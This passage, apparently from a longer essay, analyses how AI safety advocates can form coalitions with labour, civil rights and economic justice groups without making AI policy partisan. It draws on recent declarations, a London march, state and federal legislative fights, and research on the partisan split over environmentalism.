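| Standing coalition | Staff time, money and positions on future questions | A steering committee | Slowly and in public | A lot, including for statements a member never saw |

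### Separate campaigns that do not attack each other

In the loosest arrangement, each group runs its own campaign and stops telling journalists and legislators that the other's concerns are a distraction. This suits groups whose supporters would object to closer cooperation, such as a civil rights organisation whose staff remember the quarrels of 2023, or a safety group seeking support from Republicans who dislike DEI.

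Suppose a legislature is considering independent audits of advanced models, and a reporter asks a civil rights lawyer whether fears of extinction are hype. She can answer that she works on hiring software and thinks outsiders should audit both that software and advanced models. This lets her support the bill without endorsing a view she doesn't hold or giving opponents a quote to use against it. A safety researcher can answer the same way when asked whether bias is a minor problem.

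The arrangement is fragile, because the head of an organisation can promise restraint only in its official statements. Much of the 2023 dispute was between individual researchers, and nobody could have ordered them to stop. Restraint also wins no new votes. A senator who hears from two groups separately may not realise that they agree, so the groups will probably want to sign a joint document at some point.

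### The superintelligence statement

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a one-sentence call for a ban on developing superintelligence, which it defined as AI that can significantly outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built "safely and controllably", and strong public support for building it. More than 700 people initially signed, including Prince Harry, Richard Branson and Steve Bannon, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence* later listed 71,390 signatures. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

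Signing such a statement requires very little cooperation. Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, did not have to share a stage, agree on a strategy or defend each other's records. FLI issued the text for others to endorse, so most signatories had nothing to negotiate. FLI's note above the statement listed concerns ranging from "human economic obsolescence" to extinction, though not discrimination, so a union member and a computer scientist could sign for different reasons.

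FLI did not define how many scientists make a broad consensus, or how a government would measure public support, so one signatory may expect a two-year ban and another a permanent one. Critch's warning about alliances that depend on an unclear word applies here, though the confusion does less damage in a petition than in a bill.

FLI said it wanted to publicise how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, and it did, but the companies carried on. Legislators also learn little from a signature about what the signatory will do next, because signing takes an actor and a trade union about the same effort.

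### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

FLI prepared its next statement more carefully. In January 2026, about 90 people met at a Marriott hotel in New OrIeans, and none of them knew who else was coming until they walked in, according to a Verge article partly reprinted as the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). They included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives, progressive organisers and Trump supporters. The conference website, the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), lists participants from the American Civil Liberties Union, the conservative Heritage Foundation, the AFL-CIO's Tech Institute and Bannon's programme *War Room*. The secrecy probably helped attendance, because colleagues might have talked a progressive organiser out of going if she had known that *War Room*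 was coming.

FLI kept the AI companies out of the meeting. Technology executives had taken part in its 2017 conference at Asilomar in California, and Emilia Javorsky, who directs FLI's Futures Program, said that corporate influence had dominated earlier discussions. This time FLI wanted civil society organisations that were already experiencing disruption from AI, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*. The companies therefore had no chance to weaken the text, and union officials did not have to explain to their members why they had spent three days with AI executives. The exclusion applied only to the meeting, however, and Mustafa Suleyman, who has led AI development at Microsoft, later signed the declaration.

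*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) contains 33 principles under five headings. Participants wrote it over several workshops and finalised it after New Orleans, according to FLI's press release of 4 March, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). Some reports, including one in the newspaper Dawn, gave the number of principles as 34. Reporters may have counted from the conference website, which prints a principle about honesty over AI's capabilities twice.

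Several principles are close to what AI safety advocates already wanted. The declaration repeats the October demand for a ban on superintelligence almost word for word. It also calls for off-switches, independent review before companies develop highly autonomous systems that may be hard to control, and a ban on designs that let AI copy itself or resist shutdown. Other principles, drawn from neighbouring campaigns, would bar AI monopolies and government bailouts, protect children from chatbots that exploit their emotional attachment, require labels on AI-generated content, and deny AI systems legal personhood. Developers would be liable for defects and inadequate safety controls. Executives responsible for catastrophic harm or for prohibited systems aimed at children could face criminal penalties.

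The labour signatories included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO's Tech Institute. Progressive Democrats of America, Public Citizen and Ralph Nader signed from the left, and the Institute for Family Studies, Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck signed from the right. Religious signatories included the Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association. The list has since grown to 908 individuals and 313 organisations.

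Ben Cumming, head of communications at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI was the only issue on which figures as far apart as Bannon and Nader were "fighting for the same thing". That is generous, because in the version of the declaration that FLI published, signatories agree only "with the spirit" of the principles, and FLI alone signs the preamble, which warns of an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. These precautions made the declaration easier to sign, but a senator cannot tell from a signature which of the 33 principles the teachers' union would fight for and which it merely tolerates.

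None of the principles mentions discrimination or bias, even though the American Civil Liberties Union's participant in New Orleans oversees its technical work on algorithmic justice. The declaration would still help somewhat if biased software turned someone down for a job, because companies would have to be able to find out why a system caused harm and could not use AI to avoid liability. But it does not require testing for bias or mention facial recognition or policing. A principle against discrimination would probably have put off some conservative signatories, but it might also have attracted more anti-discrimination groups. DAIR, Data & Society and the civil rights organisation Color Of Change signed a separate joint statement that the AI Now Institute hosts. The Economic Security Project, an economic justice group, signed both that statement and the declaration.

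The main text also includes few of labour's demands. The declaration calls for shared prosperity and for democratic support before AI transforms work, but not for collective bargaining, retraining or payment to creative workers. The AFL-CIO's Tech Institute dealt with this by attaching its own statement, which supported the spirit of the principles and added eight policies from labour's agenda, including the protection of workers' civil rights. The statement also rejected the idea that the spread of AI is inevitable. Attaching a statement lets a partner that agrees with most of a text sign it without seeming to give up its other demands. The declaration also doesn't mention data centres, which must have made it easier for a federation that includes the building trades to support.

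Signatories also acquire some of FLI's opponents. Dawn reported that prominent people in Silicon Valley and the White House accuse FLI of spreading doom, slowing innovation and helping China. A church that signed out of concern for children may have to answer those accusations.

The declaration has brought together people who rarely sign anything together, and it gives them a text to cite when they meet legislators. FLI promised more. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, called the declaration a "North Star" for a growing movement, and FLI announced an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in five states. That spending is evidence of FLI's intentions, but not of what the other signatories will do. In polling published with the declaration, 69% of the 1,004 likely voters surveyed wanted superintelligence prohibited until someone proves it safe, but this doesn't settle much, because people who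 agree with a statement in a survey may never base their vote on it.

### The London march

Turning up to a joint protest shows more commitment than a signature, but organisers have less control over what the public hears. On 28 February 2026, PauseAI UK marched past technology companies' offices around King's Cross in London with Pull the Plug, which campaigns mainly against AI's present harms. Assemble, which promotes citizens' assemblies, also took part. Frieda Lurken, who helped to found the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, who used to work in film as a story editor, set up Pull the Plug at the end of 2025, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*.

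The partners shared a route but kept their own demands. PauseAI wanted the head of every AI company to support a pause in principle, by promising to stop if all the others did and if independent auditors checked that companies and countries were keeping to an international treaty. Pull the Plug called on the British government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions.

Before the march, PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, wrote that it was the first coalition protest he knew of by different AI activist groups (Miller 2026, *Joseph Miller's Quick takes*). He found Pull the Plug's organisers sincere and easy to work with, but he set up a separate sign-up page and kept the two brands distinct so that PauseAI's message would stay focused on the risks of future AI. In his experience, most people in AI safety favour broad protests in theory but have misgivings once they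 meet the partners.

*One year of PauseAI UK*, the group's account of its work, gives further reasons for a separate identity. People who become worried about superhuman AI can find an organisation that deals with it, and a group with its main demand in its name would find it hard to drop that demand for a short-term gain. PauseAI UK also tries to stay non-partisan by campaigning on one issue in politically neutral language. Lurken was less concerned about the boundary, telling Transformer that both sides had good points and that campaigners did not have to set present and future harms against each other.

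Outsiders did not always distinguish between the groups. MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026) attributed the calls for citizens' assemblies and for a pause to "a coalition of campaign groups". PauseAI UK could control its own placards and web page, but not the news summary that a busy official would read.

About 300 people marched at the peak. Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. A volunteer writing for Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) claimed "thousands", which no other account supports. PauseAI's London protest the previous summer had drawn only a few dozen. But PauseAI UK reported that it and Pull the Plug had brought equal numbers, and a reader of its account pointed out that only about 150 people may therefore have come for a pause. Another participant guessed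 that Pull the Plug's supporters outnumbered PauseAI's by three to one. The rise from a few dozen to 300 therefore probably overstates PauseAI's own growth.

Each side had critics who thought the other had taken over. One marcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone complained that the event felt like a general left-wing protest against big technology companies. One speaker spent most of her time on corporate power and her successful lawsuit over Apple's App Store. The marcher still thought well of PauseAI, but said he would probably skip another march if PauseAI organised it with a group he disliked. In *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, sayyesdono objected to "doomer" speeches that made AI sound more powerful than it is and had little to do with how people experience it, but was encouraged to see the different strands together.

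These are only two people's reactions, but they point to a real drawback of letting each partner choose speakers. Everyone has to stand through speeches they disagree with, and some will conclude that they are supporting the wrong cause by being there. The discussion afterwards had the same problem on a smaller scale. Participants sat at tables to talk about their worries and what should happen next. At one table, three people worried mainly about extinction and three about other things. Another table reported that its members could all agree on one point, that people should be able to hide the AI buttons in apps such as WhatsApp.

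PauseAI UK counts the turnout, the press coverage and the cooperation between the groups as successes. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said before the march that he would support a pause, and PauseAI UK does not claim that the march persuaded any other company heads to do so. It has since begun assembling a coalition for a British bill on AI liability, which would test whether groups that marched together can also agree on the wording of a bill.

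### The fight against federal pre-emption

Partners can oppose a bill for their own reasons and in their own words, without agreeing on what should replace it. In May 2025, for example, House Republicans added a clause to President Trump's tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Anti-discrimination groups would have lost laws like Colorado's, unions state rules on software that manages workers, and AI safety advocates their best chance of regulating the most advanced models.

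More than 100 organisations signed a joint letter against the clause blocking state AI laws, and AI safety groups such as Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbied against it. Many of the most useful opponents were not in a coalition with them. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected, as did 17 Republican governors, who did not want Washington to overrule their states. Their opposition mattered because the Senate could pass this particular bill by a simple majority. With 53 Republicans in the chamber, opponents needed at least four of them to remove the clause.

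Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort to keep the ban, tried to divide the opposition. He and Marsha Blackburn agreed to shorten it to five years and to exempt some laws protecting children and people's voices and likenesses. The voice and likeness laws mattered to musicians in Blackburn's state, Tennessee. Other opponents said the exemptions were too weak, and Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later. In the early hours of 1 July, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the clause.

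The vote makes senators look more united than they were. Once the clause was certain to fail, its supporters had little reason to vote to keep it, and even Cruz voted to remove it. It is hard to say how much the coalition contributed, since the governors and right-wing populists such as Bannon had more influence over Republican senators than a union or a civil rights group did. The partners did manage not to drive those Republicans away, because nobody had to endorse anyone else's programme.

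The campaign for pre-emption continued after the victory. In the autumn, Republican leaders tried to put a similar measure in the annual defence bill, but they gave up in December. Trump then signed his executive order against state AI laws, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. An order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so in 2026 the White House also asked Congress to override state rules, while the Justice Department and the FTC challenged Colorado's act. Opponents who had won by pressuring senators now also had to deal with judges and agency officials, who have less reason to worry about angry constituents.

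Cruz's offer shows how a later proposal could split the partners. Suppose Congress offered strict federal tests for dangerous models in exchange for cancelling state laws on algorithmic discrimination. AI safety advocates might gain more from this than from any state law, while their allies would lose years of work. A promise to tell the others before negotiating is more realistic than a promise never to accept such an offer, which would be hard to keep. Advance notice would at least give the others time to respond.

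### Co-sponsoring California's safety bills

The Senate's vote left California free to enforce a safety law of its own, which a mixed group of sponsors had been trying to get passed since 2024. In California, an outside organisation can sponsor a bill. The sponsor helps write the text, finds witnesses and lobbies for the bill alongside the legislator who introduces it, and everyone in the legislature knows who the sponsors are.

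Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat, introduced the first bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm sponsored it together with Encode and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns for economic justice. The bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take precautions against catastrophic harm, be able to shut the models down, hire independent auditors and protect whistleblowers.

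The bill also provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give researchers and smaller organisations access to the machines needed for advanced AI. This addressed the economic justice concern that only a few rich companies can afford to build or study such systems. CalCompute would not have directly prevented a catastrophe, but with it in the bill, each sponsor could show its supporters something they wanted.

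Co-sponsors also have to accept amendments to the bill. In August 2024, under industry pressure, Wiener dropped a planned state agency for advanced models and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred, but he kept CalCompute. The safety groups gave up more of their demands than their partner did, mainly because the companies had aimed most of their objections at those demands. Critics also dismissed the dangers the bill addressed as science fiction, and the economic justice sponsor had to answer that charge along with the other sponsors.

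SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign SB 1047, California's AI safety bill. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, so the dispute was largely within one party. Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that rules for only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, and that the bill applied regardless of whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Anti-discrimination groups have made much the same complaint about AI safety proposals, and having a broader set of sponsors did not protect the bill from it.

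Wiener introduced a milder bill, SB 53, in 2025. Encode and the economic justice group were sponsors again, and the Secure AI Project, also a safety organisation, replaced the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm. The bill required large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It dropped the earlier bill's requirements for a shutdown capability and independent audits. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

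Much the same alliance had lost and then won with the same governor, so the alliance cannot be the main reason for the difference. The demands were weaker the second time. Newsom had also asked experts for advice after the veto, and Wiener built the new bill around their recommendations on transparency. Anthropic endorsed it. The sponsors' persistence probably mattered more than their variety, because they kept working together for a year after the defeat and had a new bill ready when the politics improved.

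The partners did not gain equally from the law. The safety sponsors won enforceable duties, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The economic justice sponsor has so far won only a plan for the CalCompute cluster. That provision sets up a consortium to design the cluster, with three of its 14 seats reserved for labour organisations, but it takes effect only if the legislature provides the money. An ally that wants a clause requiring public spending would do well to ask for the money in the same bill.

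Unions did worse on their own priority. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom vetoed SB 7, a bill backed by California's union federation to stop employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire workers. AI safety advocates had not co-sponsored SB 7 and had no obligation to fight for it, but a union leader deciding whether to support the next safety bill may still ask whether they helped.

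### The Pro-Human AI Coalition

Some of the people who met in New Orleans have since helped set up a permanent organisation, the Pro-Human AI Coalition. Its chief executive is Tomicah Tillemann, and it describes itself as an alliance of more than 50 organisations on four continents. Its co-founders include Aguirre of FLI and the businessman Frank McCourt, founder of Project Liberty, which campaigns for people to control their own data. Members include Americans for Responsible Innovation, AI Safety Asia and the AI Whistleblowers Initiative.

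Partners in a standing coalition don't have to organise from scratch for each new bill. Shared staff can follow legislation in several countries, circulate drafts and respond within a day, which 50 separate organisations would struggle to do. The Pro-Human AI Coalition plans to coordinate policy, test campaign messages, work with countries other than the United States and China, and encourage demand for better AI products. It also wants to design an architecture for AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair". The coalition will still have to show that its members can act together on these plans.

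The last plan could cause trouble because partners disagree about whether companies should release powerful models openly, and a group that wants a pause may not want its name on any project to build AI. When a new question comes up, somebody has to decide the coalition's position, and members who disagree have to accept it, stay silent or leave. Leaving a standing coalition gives journalists more of a story about a split than taking a name off a joint statement does.

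The membership of the steering committee therefore matters. Its members are FLI, Project Liberty, the investment and grant-making group Omidyar Network, the Montreal research institute Mila and a firm called Ergo Impact, none of which is a union or a civil rights organisation. FLI and Omidyar Network both give grants to other groups, and a small member hoping for one may hesitate to disagree with them. A large union would not have this problem, but it would have little reason to let five other organisations speak for its members.

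A coalition can reduce these risks by letting members opt out of individual positions and publishing each position with the names of the members who support it. A union could then support liability for developers without endorsing an open AI system, and AI safety advocates could stay out of a campaign that only one political party supports. This would slow the coalition down, because staff would have to ask every member before each announcement.

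## How a cause comes to be seen as one party's

Members of a coalition cannot choose which politicians take up their cause. Few voters will ever read an AI bill, so most judge one partly by who else supports it. A Republican who knows only that several famous Democrats support a bill will count that against it.

### How the association forms

Suppose a bill in Congress to protect whistleblowers at AI companies has sponsors from both parties. A Democrat running for president begins to praise it in her speeches, and Democratic voters who had no opinion adopt hers. Some Republican voters turn against the bill because they distrust her, even though no Republican leader has told them to. Political scientists call this an out-group cue, a signal from the other side that people take as a reason to take the opposite position.

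Her allies in Congress then put the bill into a larger package with paid leave and easier union recruitment, because that pleases more of the groups that support their party. A Republican senator who liked the original bill now has to vote for the rest as well to support it. He can no longer tell conservative voters that his vote is only about reporting dangers.

She wins the election but lacks the votes to pass the package, so she puts part of it into an executive order, which her Republican successor revokes. Trump did the same to Biden's order on AI, and American climate policy has been through similar reversals for decades. Bill Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol and George W. Bush rejected it. Barack Obama took the country into the Paris Agreement, Trump took it out, Biden rejoined and Trump left again. After a few such reversals, even people who know nothing else about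 a policy associate it with one party.

Opponents also look for a label that lets people dismiss a bill without discussing its clauses, and that they can reuse against the next bill. "Woke AI" is already used this way against rules on discrimination, and "doomer" could be used against rules on catastrophic risk.

Meanwhile, Republicans who work for the organisations behind the cause leave for other jobs, and donors who favour Republicans stop giving. The remaining staff know fewer Republicans to call when a bill needs votes, and the remaining donors may expect support on other issues. These changes make the cause's association with one party hard to undo, even after the politician who started it has retired.

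A cause can go through these steps in a different order or skip some, and advocates control only a few of them. They decide what goes into their platform and whom they hire, but they cannot stop a candidate from praising their bill.

### American environmentalism

Environmentalism is the best-known American example of a cause that came to be seen as one party's. Jeffrey Heninger studied it for AI Impacts, a research group that mainly studies the future of AI. In *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan*, he argues that the environment divides the American parties more than other issues do, more than it divides parties in other countries, and more than it once did in the United States. A Republican president, Richard Nixon, created the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970, and another, George H. W. Bush, signed a major law against acid rain 20 years later.

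Early environmental campaigns were mostly local. People fought smog in Los Angeles, pollution after a river caught fire in Ohio, and plans for dams in the Grand Canyon. In the late 1980s, much of the movement's attention shifted to climate change. Heninger blames the partisanship that followed on particular people's choices, rather than on anything inherently left-wing about the subject. According to *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, a summary of his report, scientists and environmentalists sought alliances with Democratic politicians in the 1980s and early 1990s, but not with Republicans who would still have listened. Their main ally was Al Gore, who moved from the House to the Senate and then became vice president.

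The defeat of a 1993 energy tax worsened the partisan divide over climate policy. The Clinton administration had proposed a tax on the energy content of fuels, known as the BTU tax after the British thermal unit. Heninger thinks it was poorly designed because it taxed energy rather than greenhouse gases and exempted favoured industries. The House passed it but the Senate dropped it, and Newt Gingrich's Republicans campaigned against it in 1994, when they won the House.

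The second defeat was the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set emission limits for rich countries. Months before negotiators finished it, the Senate voted 95–0 against any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy or set limits for the United States but not for developing countries. Heninger loosely describes this as the whole Senate rejecting the protocol. Clinton's administration signed it anyway and never asked the Senate to ratify it. In Heninger's account, such failures gave fossil fuel companies an opening to ally with Republicans. But even in 1995, he says, only one conservative think tank regularly promoted scepticism about climate change, so environmentalists might still have won over some of the others.

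He also blames mission creep, the gradual widening of an organisation's aims. Environmental organisations now take liberal positions on many other issues and reliably endorse one party. He points out that more people agree with such a group about the environment alone than about the environment, abortion and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict together.

He thinks partisanship made environmental laws harder to pass and left policy dependent on who was president, without making the environmentalists' cause more popular.

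In AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, Heninger compares the AI safety movement to environmentalism in the 1960s, when most of the public had not yet made up its mind. His most important advice is to make allies in both parties, including congressional staff and think tank analysts. He says campaigners should not give up on one party once the two start to diverge, because they can diverge further. He thinks Al Gore could have made his 2006 film on climate change less divisive by working with a Republican such as John McCain or Arnold Schwarzenegger. Heninger also advises campaigners to avoid pushing flawed bills that are likely to lose, to take no position on most other issues, and to keep their factual claims separate from their policy proposals.

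He also recommends local campaigns, because local politics is less partisan and national parties often have no obvious position on local questions. A dispute over one data centre may bring together neighbours who have never voted for the same party. He warns against letting such a partnership define the whole movement.

Heninger wants AI safety advocates to "cast as wide of a net as possible" and to work with people who are culturally very different from them.

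### Whether environmentalists could have prevented the split

Heninger admits that it is risky to learn too much from one case. *A review of "Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?"* is more critical, and the reviewer would have recommended rejecting Heninger's report if it had been submitted to an academic conference. The reviewer accepts that the split happened and finds the idea that Clinton and Gore were partly to blame somewhat compelling, but complains that Heninger seems to think environmentalists could have "magicked up a Republican Al Gore". The reviewer also says the report contains little evidence of what the environmental movement itself did in those years, and does not explain which decisions the movement should have made differently or what would have followed.

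The criticism also weakens the argument about mission creep. According to the reviewer, the report concedes that it is unclear how closely environmental organisations were associated with social justice when the split began. If they mostly widened their aims later, doing so may have deepened the split or resulted from it, but cannot have started it. The mission creep argument is the part of this history most relevant to AI safety advocates considering alliances, and it is among the least well supported.

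The reviewer suggests instead that environmentalists and fossil fuel companies had incompatible interests and were both powerful enough to find a party to represent them. On this view, the conflict broke out in the 1990s because that was when politicians first proposed climate policies that would have cost the companies a lot of money. This explanation fits the timing at least as well as Heninger's. Heninger could reply that fossil fuel companies operate in countries where the parties are less divided. But Australia and Canada, which also export large amounts of fossil fuel, have had bitter party fights over carbon prices.

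General polarisation explains less about how the parties' split over the environment began. American parties have moved apart on many issues, but that alone would not make the environment more partisan than most other issues. Polarisation may explain why the gap kept growing after the 1990s.

These explanations have different implications for an alliance. If Heninger is right, AI safety advocates can prevent a partisan split by choosing their allies carefully. If the reviewer's alternative is right, AI companies will find a party to defend them as soon as a bill seriously threatens their profits, whoever supports the bill. Advocates who had turned down the unions' help to seem neutral would then have lost votes without preventing the split. But the advice to look for Republican allies holds under both explanations, since a bill with powerful opponents needs every supporter it can find.

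### Which politicians voters were hearing from

In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) argue that Democratic politicians unintentionally played a large part in making Republican voters sceptical about climate change, which many people blame on misinformation from fossil fuel companies. They used nearly 200 opinion polls to measure public scepticism quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and yearly from 1986. They then used software to analyse news coverage over the same period for possible causes, including statements from each party's politicians. Changes in scepticism, including among Republicans, were associated with these statements, especially those from Democrats.

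Such a pattern may have other causes, because Democrats talk most about the climate when a climate bill is before Congress, which is also when companies lobby hardest and conservative commentators are angriest. Merkley and Stecula therefore added an experiment in which 3,000 Americans, recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, saw different party cues. They conclude that the results together support their explanation. But an experiment that tests whether a cue changes survey answers can't establish how much of a 20-year trend came from such cues.

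They made the case against the usual story more bluntly in an essay for the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank. They wrote that even mainstream conservative outlets had a more mixed record than people assume, and that Republicans overwhelmingly heard warnings about the climate from politicians they opposed. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate* on the subject, they say there is relatively little evidence that the misinformation campaign directly reached or influenced the public in a meaningful way. Companies could still have influenced the public indirectly, through Republican legislators and think tanks that voters followed. The two explanations are compatible, and Heninger's account includes both.

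Merkley and Stecula studied cues from politicians, but unions and civil rights organisations are not parties, and most of their leaders are less famous than a vice-president. The findings suggest that a prominent Democrat who makes AI safety her signature issue is more likely to make it look partisan than a union's name on a list of 40 signatories. An alliance with unions may still make such a Democrat's involvement more likely, because unions invite the politicians they know to speak at their events, and most of those politicians are Democrats.

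### The Green New Deal

The Green New Deal, a plan to combine action on the climate with economic and social reforms, became partisan unusually fast. Researchers surveyed voters in late 2018, describing some of its basic ideas without mentioning a party, and found support among both Republicans and Democrats. DeSmog, a news site that supports action on climate change, acknowledged in *Green New Deal Has Broad Bipartisan Support* (2019) that most voters had not heard of the plan. It also reported that conservative media were already attacking the plan and its most visible champion, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. She is now one of the two sponsors of the bill for a moratorium on AI data centres.

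The Green New Deal went from obscurity to national prominence in four months, which gave Gustafson, Rosenthal and colleagues (2019) what they call a natural field experiment, since they could compare people's opinions before and after the publicity. *The development of partisan polarization over the Green New Deal* reports that the gap between the parties grew because Republicans' support fell, and that the fall was associated with following conservative media and with knowing more about the plan. Their *Changes in Awareness of and Support for the Green New Deal* (2019) reports that in April 2019 opposition was especially strong among Republicans who had heard "a lot" about the plan, while Democrats' support had stayed high.

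People chose whether to watch Fox News, so those already inclined to dislike the Green New Deal may have watched more. Republicans may also have disliked the plan's details once they learned them, in which case they were reacting to the policy rather than the party. By autumn, Democrats and Republicans barely agreed on what the plan was for. In a survey cited in Bucknell Institute for Public Policy's *A Timeline of Public Opinion on the Green New Deal* (2019), 65% of Democrats thought "it is necessary to combat climate change" described the plan very well. Only 22% of Republicans agreed, and 55% said it did not describe the plan well at all.

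The name "Green New Deal" may also have put people off. McConnell expects rural Americans to judge such a package by its political and cultural associations as well as its policies, and cites preliminary evidence from Gustafson and colleagues that the phrase may itself have become a party cue. If so, the same policies would lose some Republican support because of the name.

Coalitions that give their programme a memorable name face the same danger. The name helps supporters recognise each other, but it also lets opponents attack the whole programme at once instead of clause by clause. Polls showing Republican support for AI rules may also mean as little as the 2018 survey did, if most respondents have not yet heard a politician they dislike praise those rules.

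### What happens when campaigners add economic and social demands

Supporters of the Green New Deal expected that adding other causes would win over more people than it drove away. Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020), in *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action*, tested this on 2,476 Americans in the summer of 2019. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people chose between two randomly generated policy packages. Each package could include a carbon tax, a social policy and an economic policy, and listed its cost and its sponsoring party. Randomising the contents let the researchers calculate how much each item changed the chance that people chose a package.

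Every added policy helped, though not with everyone:

| Added policy | Change in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) | Effect among Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Job guarantee | +12 | No clear effect |
| Affordable housing | +11 | No clear effect |
| Unionised clean energy jobs | +10 | No clear effect |
| $15 minimum wage | +9 | No clear effect |
| Free college tuition | +8 | Fell |
| Government-run health insurance | +7 | Fell |
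| Retraining for fossil fuel workers | +6 | No clear effect |

Health insurance and free college raised total support but also widened the party gap. Suppose, for example, that equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans vote on a climate plan that 80% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support. If adding health insurance raises support to 96% among Democrats and lowers it to 36% among Republicans, average support rises from 60% to 66%, and the gap between the parties grows from 40 points to 60. This would help campaigners in a referendum but might hurt them in a Senate where they need Republican votes.

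The results are encouraging for an alliance with unions, since adding unionised jobs won a lot of support without a detectable loss among Republicans. People also preferred a bill with sponsors from both parties to one that only Democrats sponsored. Republicans accounted for the whole difference, so a Republican co-sponsor seems to win over Republicans without losing Democrats. A package that raised a household's monthly energy costs by $55 was 21 points less popular than one that raised them by $10, a bigger effect than any added policy had. Voters may care more about what a bill would cost them than about who is in the coalition behind it.

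However, the experiment made people choose between two packages. Someone who disliked both still had to pick one, so a 10-point gain does not mean that another 10% of Americans would support the policy if the alternative were no policy.

Marshall, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization*, used a simpler design and got less encouraging results. In 2021 they divided 2,521 American adults, half liberal and half conservative, into five groups. One group rated four climate policies presented alone. The other four groups each rated the same policies combined with one addition: social justice measures, economic redistribution, better infrastructure or a pause in new EPA regulations. Ratings ran from 0 for strong opposition to 1 for strong support, and the researchers did not mention any party.

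None of the additions raised support. Economic redistribution and infrastructure measures made no detectable difference. Social justice measures, such as a commission to monitor how policies affect women and racial minorities, lowered average support by 0.05, because conservatives liked the package less and liberals did not like it significantly more. The gap in support between liberals and conservatives grew from 0.27 to 0.35, but this change was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.08).

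A pause on EPA regulations, meant to attract conservatives, lowered support for the package by 0.08. It also halved the gap between liberals and conservatives, to 0.13, but only because liberal support fell while conservative support stayed the same. Similarly, an AI safety group that paired its bill with a ban on "woke AI" might lose liberal supporters without gaining conservative ones. Support for the bill would then be less partisan but lower overall.

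The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. In UC Santa Barbara's *Climate change policies lose popularity when combined with pausing regulations*, Marshall and her co-authors note that redistribution produced a pattern similar to the earlier one, with support rising among Democrats and unchanged among Republicans, though the differences were too small to be significant. People comparing two packages may also notice an attractive extra that they would ignore when rating one package alone. Matt Burgess, a co-author, adds that the average American is economically liberal and socially conservative, so redistribution has more supporters than social justice does.

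If the same is true of AI, adding labour demands to a safety bill would probably lose less Republican support than adding demands about discrimination. That is a reason to put the two in different bills, not to avoid anti-discrimination groups. The loss of support also depends on the particular demand. The social justice additions included reserving a quarter of new infrastructure contracts for businesses owned by women or racial minorities, which is much more divisive than letting someone appeal against a computer's decision on a loan.

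### Arguing for a policy in terms of race

Campaigners can also link a policy with one party through the arguments they make for it. The political scientists Micah English and Joshua Kalla tested this with six policies, listed in Slow Boring's *If you want to talk about racism, talk about racism*: a $15 minimum wage, forgiving $50,000 of student debt, looser housing rules, the Green New Deal, public health insurance for everyone and marijuana reform. None of the policies treats people differently by race, but supporters can argue that each would narrow racial gaps or that it would help poor and working people.

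When English and Kalla combined all the policies and respondents, the class argument was mildly persuasive. They found no evidence that arguments about race, or about race and class together, persuaded people, according to Campus Reform's *Yale Prof*. Campus Reform is a conservative outlet with an interest in this conclusion, but it quotes the researchers' own statement that racial framing "decreases support for race-neutral progressive policies". The Democratic Strategist, written for the other side, also reports that the racial argument did worse than the class argument, and even worse than neutral wording. Among Black Americans, class arguments were just as popular as racial ones.

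An AI safety group and a civil rights organisation that both want independent audits could therefore tell the general public that customers deserve to know whether a product works. They would lose little by doing so and might keep some Republican support. But nobody can explain a requirement to test hiring software for racial bias without mentioning race. A civil rights organisation also has members who joined because of discrimination and would wonder why its leaders had stopped talking about it. The partners can avoid this problem if each makes its own argument to its own supporters and they use neutral wording in the text they share.

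All these experiments used climate or economic policies, many of which voters already linked with Democrats. An alliance might harm an AI bill less, because fewer people connect AI safety with a party, or more, because people have little else to judge the bill by. Advocates could test this before committing to an alliance. They could describe the same audit rule to four random groups of voters, naming a different supporter to each (a union, a civil rights organisation, a Republican senator or nobody), and compare how Republicans and Democrats in each group respond.

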